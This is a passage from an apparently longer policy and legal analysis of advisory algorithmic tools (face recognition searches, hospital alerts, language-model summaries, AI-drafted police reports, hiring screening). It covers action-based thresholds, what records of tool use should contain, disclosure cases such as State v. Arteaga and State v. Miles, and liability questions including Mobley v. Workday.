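| 4 | The harm is grave and permanent, and no later check would prevent it | Proof that the whole process meets a very high threshold; otherwise the agency should not use the output for this action |

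Each grade applies to an action rather than a tool, so one output can have several grades. A legislature can forbid a use for reasons such as privacy, whatever the grade.

When a face search returns a candidate, using the person's name to look for an alibi in records the police already hold is grade 1. Even a lead that is right 36 percent of the time justifies that check, which may clear the person before an officer contacts them.

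A lineup belongs in grade 3, even though it seems harmless compared with an arrest. Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021) explain in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* that looking at a suspect's face changes the witness's memory, so a later test can't measure the original memory. If the software has found a lookalike, putting that person in a lineup may also permanently spoil the witness's evidence about the real culprit. Police should have independent evidence before the lineup, as Detroit now requires.

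An arrest is also grade 3. If the threshold is 90 percent, the lineup in the earlier example would fall well short at 48 percent, but the phone record would be enough because it raised the chance to 97 percent. A department that doesn't know the error rate of its searches can still make an arrest if the other evidence would justify one on its own.

A nurse who receives a hospital deterioration alert can examine the patient within minutes, so a false alarm does little harm. If missing a deteriorating patient is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a visit is justified when the chance of deterioration is above about 2 percent. The Epic sepsis alerts in the Michigan study were right about 12 percent of the time, well above that threshold.

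But false alarms do more harm as their number grows. If 12 percent of alerts are correct, 100 alerts a day would send nurses to 88 patients who didn't need them. At 15 minutes each, those visits would take 22 hours of nursing time, and nurses might start to ignore the alerts. The hospitals in Escobar's study limited this problem by having specially trained nurses review the alerts remotely before contacting the ward.

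This use is grade 2. The hospital can run the system for a few weeks without showing staff the alerts, and count how many come before doctors have noticed a problem. Starting a risky treatment because of an alert needs a higher threshold. If giving the treatment unnecessarily is a quarter as bad as withholding it from someone who needs it, the threshold is 20 percent, so an alert that is right 12 percent of the time would not justify treatment without an examination. Using a low score to send a patient home is grade 3, because no nurse would be there to notice if the patient deteriorated.

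If a language model's summary of a benefits file leaves out a medical letter, an official can't tell from the summary alone. If the official always reads the file as well, the summary has little influence and is grade 1. If the official reads only the summary, it may determine the decision even though it contains no recommendation.

An agency can measure how much disagreement the summaries add by using 1,000 closed files. Suppose two officials who read the complete files reach different decisions in 80 cases, while an official who reads the summaries disagrees with one who reads the files in 130. The summaries probably account for about 50 of those 130 disagreements, which occur in 5 percent of the files. If the agency instead compared decisions based on the summaries with perfect decisions, it would blame the software for disagreements that officials have anyway.

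Approving a claim from the summary could be grade 2, since the agency can correct an overpayment later, though it shouldn't casually reclaim money someone has already spent on food. Refusing or stopping a benefit is grade 3, because a successful appeal restores the money but not a home lost in the meantime, and many people never appeal. The simplest way to meet the standard is to let officials approve claims from the summary but require them to read the full file before refusing one.

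## Recording, disclosing and challenging the use of a tool

A rule that officials must read the whole file before refusing a benefit, or that police need independent evidence before a lineup, cannot be enforced if nobody can find out whether it was followed. Someone has to record what the tool produced and what people did with it, and the person affected has to learn that the record exists.

### What a record should contain

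A good record lets a stranger to the case work out what the output contributed. The table uses a face search as the example.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The original image, its source and every edited copy | An outsider can check whether the tool's test results apply to such an image, and whether it shows the culprit at all. In Fargo, police had searched with the photo from a fake ID. |
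| The software's name and version | An update can change the error rate. |
| The settings and the database | The threshold determines whether the search can come back empty, and the database determines whose face can appear. |
| Every search, including those that found nothing | Officers who try one database after another have more chances of finding a lookalike. |
| The full candidate list | It shows whom else police could have investigated, and whether other pictures of the suspect ranked high. |
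| Each score and its scale | A score of 93 means little to someone who doesn't know what strangers usually score. |
| The reviewer, their training and their first decision | The agency can test that person, and can see whether a second reviewer changed their mind. |
| The time spent | A review that lasted two seconds wasn't a review. |
| What the investigator checked next, and what it showed | Others can judge whether the later evidence was independent, and whether any of it pointed away from the suspect. |

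The software can log most of this automatically. For a hospital alert, the record should include the patient's data as they stood when the alert appeared, because staff add to the chart later. For a language model's summary, it should include the instructions, the source documents and the first version of the text.

Keeping such records intrudes on privacy, since most of the people pictured in a candidate list are innocent. An agency can limit who sees the list and delete it once the time for appeals has passed, but deleting it the day after the search protects the agency more than the people pictured.

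### *State v. Arteaga*

The day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with his pistol. Police sent a still from the security video to a state intelligence center, which found no match but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective chose a new still, ran a search and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match." Two employees picked Arteaga from separate photo lineups. One had not been there during the robbery and was remembering a customer from earlier visits.

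The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) lists the 13 items Arteaga's lawyers requested. They included the software's name, version and source code, its error rates and NIST results, the original and edited images, the scores, the candidate list, details of the database, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. These requests cover most of the table above, but the lawyers didn't ask how long the analyst had looked at the faces.

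Prosecutors handed over the match report and the top ten candidates for each still. Many of the results came in two sets, so the New York police had apparently searched two databases or used two programs, but it was unclear from the papers which. The trial judge refused to order further disclosure. In her view, the search had produced "nothing more than a photograph that resembles" the still, and the witnesses had supplied the probable cause.

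The appeals court reversed that decision in June 2023. It pointed out that if the match was wrong, the robber was not in the lineup. It added that the other candidates might include the real culprit, and that a poor search would raise doubts about the rest of the investigation. Prosecutors had called the material's value speculative, but the court replied that nobody could judge it without seeing the material. The court also ruled that Arteaga did not have to subpoena the New York police himself, because they had run the search at New Jersey's request and were therefore part of the prosecution team.

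Arteaga gained little from this victory. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors then said they couldn't provide the details, largely because police in another state had made the match. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. His plea isn't evidence of whether the match was right. The state public defender's office said its lawyers were getting similar answers in other cases. The ruling may have helped some people, though. Arteaga recalls that a stranger hugged him in a courthouse holding cell and said he was going home because of it.

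A disclosure order needs a consequence for disobeying it. For example, a judge could exclude a lineup identification if the prosecution can't explain how the suspect came to be in the lineup. A police department can avoid this problem by sending its images only to agencies that agree to supply a full record of the search.

### What New Jersey now requires

In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court extended part of this ruling to most cases and narrowed the rest. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021, an informant watched a street video, identified a man in it by his nickname and gave police the man's Instagram name. Police ran the profile picture through face recognition, which returned Tybear Miles as a match.

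In its brief, the State of New Jersey argued that the search was irrelevant, because the informant's tip would have led officers to the same witnesses anyway. This may be true, but Miles disputed it, and he could hardly test it without knowing what police had done. The court unanimously ordered two kinds of disclosure:

- what police used, including the software's name, maker and version, published error rates, the database and the operator
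- how they used it, including the original and edited images and the matches

The court said this basic information will usually be the minimum for a fair trial. It refused to apply the 13-item list automatically. Prosecutors don't have to hand over source code or other trade secrets unless the defendant shows a particular need for them. Miles's lawyer had told the court he wasn't sure the code would help.

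The four pages that prosecutors had already produced in *Miles* show how poor a record can be. They came from what appeared to be two searches. Miles ranked eighth out of ten in one, and five pictures of him took the first five places in the other. The state police had no record of any request, and the public defender's office couldn't tell where the results came from.

A better record might have helped the prosecution, since the agreement among the top pictures in the second search makes the lead more likely to be right. But even a correct lead would show only that Miles was the man in the Instagram picture, and no witness said that he fired the gun.

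The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other groups argued in a brief in the case that each search carries its own risk of error (EPIC, 2025). This is a good reason to disclose the details of the search as well as the product's general accuracy.

### Do the other names count as favorable evidence?

New Jersey's rules give defendants anything relevant in the prosecution's file. Defendants in many other places depend more heavily on *Brady v. Maryland*, which has three conditions. The evidence must be favorable, because it either suggests innocence or undermines a prosecution witness. The prosecution or the police must have withheld it, even unintentionally. It must also be material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

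Goldberg (2021) argued in *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* that candidate lists and scores often meet these conditions. The other faces on a list are possible alternative suspects, and a low score casts doubt on the match. It might have done so for Willie Lynch, whose match had no more than one star for confidence. Goldberg also reported that the public defender in Pinellas County, Florida, had never received face recognition results under *Brady*, despite heavy use of the sheriff's system.

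Prosecutors can fairly argue that a search without a threshold always returns a full list, so the presence of other names is weak evidence that someone else committed the crime. A name is much more useful to the defense if that person ranked above the defendant, lived near the scene or had committed similar crimes. But the defense can't learn this without the list, as happened to Lynch. It makes more sense to disclose the list routinely, under an order that protects the people on it, than to let prosecutors guess which names would matter.

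*Brady* also offers little protection to defendants who plead guilty. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose, before a plea agreement, evidence that merely undermines their witnesses. Prosecutors could argue that most details of a face search belong in that category.

### Disclosure laws and trade secrets

Some legislatures have stopped relying on *Brady*. Washington and Colorado require agencies that used face recognition on a defendant to tell the defendant in good time before trial. Maryland also requires prosecutors to identify the system and databases used.

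Even a bare notice is valuable, because without one a defendant may have to guess that police used the software. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, cites a Michigan case as an example of courts refusing requests for disclosure as "too speculative." But a notice that arrives shortly before trial is too late for anyone who has already pleaded guilty. A legislature could fix this by requiring disclosure in the warrant application and before any plea.

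Vendors and police sometimes object that the details are trade secrets. Lesley describes a 2019 case in which New York police used face recognition to find a man accused of stealing socks, and prosecutors cited trade secrets when he asked about the search. Between 2013 and 2018, courts in at least five states refused access to information about algorithms for this reason. The concern is sometimes legitimate, because a competitor could profit from a company's source code.

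Most of a face recognition search record contains no trade secrets, because the image, the edits, the candidate list and the reviewer's notes don't show how the algorithm works. A court can let the defense's expert examine the rest under an order not to share it. Idaho doesn't let anyone use trade secrets to block a defendant's request for information about the risk scores that judges use at bail hearings. Lesley suggests similar laws for face recognition.

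New Jersey's test of particular need is a compromise, but it favors defendants who can afford an expert. Arteaga's expert explained why each missing item mattered. Miles had not produced an expert, and the court found that his record didn't contain enough to decide the question. A defendant may learn more from being allowed to run test searches than from seeing the code, which doesn't reveal an error rate.

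### Police reports drafted by AI

The AI tools that draft police reports work from body camera recordings or an officer's dictated notes. The officer corrects and signs the draft, and agencies present this signature as the safeguard. The Arizona Department of Public Safety says the trooper remains the author and must check the draft against body camera video and other evidence. A supervisor then reviews it, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

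This policy requires much more than a signature, but an officer who follows it may save little time, since an hour of video takes an hour to watch. Some mistakes are obvious without watching the video. Police in Heber City, Utah, tested a tool that picked up a Disney film playing in the background and generated a report of an officer turning into a frog. A wrong time, or a phrase such as "slurred speech" that the officer never used, is much easier to miss. The experiments on reviewers described earlier give little reason to think that officers will catch such errors just because they have to sign the report.

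If the agency keeps the software's first draft, a defense lawyer can compare it with the final report and the recording to see what the software got wrong and whether the officer noticed. Without the draft, an officer whose report turns out to be false can blame the software, and nobody can check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon, a large supplier of police equipment, had designed its drafting tool not to keep the original draft. An Axon manager had explained that the company didn't want to create disclosure problems for its customers.

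Since January 2026, California has required agencies to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. The report must also disclose the use of AI, and the agency must record who used the tool and which recordings went into it. Utah requires a disclosure and the officer's certification that the report is accurate, which takes less work but leaves fewer records to check.

In the Arizona drunk-driving case mentioned earlier, the judge got a disclosure without a record. On October 29, 2026, a trooper stopped Anthony Quidera on a Phoenix interstate, allegedly for driving at about 100 miles an hour. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and all six signs of intoxication in a roadside test. The report ended with a note that an AI tool called Truleo had assisted and that all the facts came from the officer's account.

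At Quidera's first hearing, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. Henderson reports that Fenzel also had doubts about the officer's signature. Fenzel released Quidera because he couldn't determine probable cause, but Quidera still faced the charges, and he missed his next court date on November 12.

Sean Harrington, who directs an AI and law program at Arizona State University, was unconvinced. He told The Phoenix Focal (*Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report*, 2026) that no rule stops officers from using AI to draft these statements, and that they are still responsible for the facts. That seems right, since a trooper who swears to having smelled alcohol is answerable for the claim whoever typed it. But Fenzel also had to decide whether the trooper had adopted each claim, and the note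 disclosed only that the software had helped. A note that the trooper had dictated the observations and the software had tidied the grammar, if that was what happened, would have been more useful to him.

The ruling also gives officers a reason to leave out such notes, since Fenzel would probably have found probable cause if the trooper had done so. Officers may decide that being honest is too risky unless omitting a note also has consequences.

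The county's prosecutors responded quickly. They emailed police agencies about AI disclosures, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026). The email followed a second case with the same problem, a domestic violence arrest in Gilbert, and included proposed wording for officers to use, according to *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026). Better wording will help only if a judge can learn from it what the software did and the agency keeps the drafts as evidence.

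### Who answers for a mistake

When an advisory output leads to harm, the vendor can say that the user made the decision, and the user can say that the software was wrong. Both may be right, and the injured person may have nobody to sue.

Vendors prepare for legal challenges in their contracts and on their products, as with Clearview AI's disclaimer and UnitedHealth's description of nH Predict as a guide. Even the note on Quidera's arrest report attributed the content to the officer's own observations. A contract disclaimer doesn't bind the person police arrest, who never signed it, but it helps the vendor argue that it told everyone to check the result and that the officer caused the arrest by failing to do so.

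An officer can also claim qualified immunity and argue that trusting a widely used tool was a reasonable mistake, though the detective in *Osorio v. Kilmer* did not get the case dismissed on that ground. A city is liable for its officers' violations only if its own policy, custom or poor training caused them. The judge who signed the warrant is immune, and so is the prosecutor for most work in court.

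Immunity rules exist because officers have to act on incomplete information, and many would hesitate to make lawful arrests if every honest mistake could ruin them. But immunity makes more sense for a single officer's judgment than for a department that chose an untested tool and had years to test it.

A good record can show who was best placed to prevent a particular error. The allocation below is a suggestion, not a statement of law.

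| What the record shows | Who could most easily have prevented the error |
|---|---|
| The software often returned strangers for images like this one, and the vendor knew but kept quiet | The vendor |
| The vendor warned against such images, and the agency allowed them | The agency |
| A reviewer with 200 lists to check that day passed on a weak match within seconds | The agency, which set the workload |
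| A detective found an alibi and left it out of the warrant application | The detective |

An agency can use the purchase contract to require the vendor to disclose known errors, permit independent tests and keep logs.

Disclaimers will soon protect vendors less in the European Union. New product liability rules, which EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and prevent companies from using contract terms to escape liability to people their defective products injure. The rules mainly cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they will help an injured patient more than someone who is turned down for a job or wrongly arrested.

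### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched American case on vendors concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, but not the employers.

Workday denies the claims and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Federal discrimination laws apply to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be an agent, the law firm Seyfarth reports. She found that customers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump.

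This approach is based on what the software does rather than its advisory label, much like the EU Court of Justice's approach in *SCHUFA*. It also makes it harder for vendors to avoid liability. If only employers were liable, a vendor whose software screened applicants for thousands of them could leave each one to answer separately for the same flaw.

By April 2026 the court had conditionally let other older applicants join the age discrimination claim, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026). On June 22 Judge Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software in California. Workday won part of its motion (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*), but Fellows (2026) says in *The Workday AI litigation moves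 forward* that the judge largely ruled against the company. As of July, no court had decided whether Workday is liable.

So far Lin has had to assume that Mobley's allegations are true. To win, Mobley would have to prove that the software discriminated and that customers handed the decision over to it. A rejection that arrives within minutes suggests that no person read the application, but it could also come from a simple rule the employer set, such as requiring a license the applicant didn't have. Logs of each employer's settings, the software's scores and the time recruiters spent could settle much of this.

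Even a complete victory for Mobley wouldn't help an applicant whom the software rejected by mistake but without discrimination. It also wouldn't directly affect companies that sell face recognition to police, because the case depends on the wording of employment laws. But it would give vendors of hiring software a reason to keep good records, since a vendor that says its customers make the decisions would need evidence that they do.
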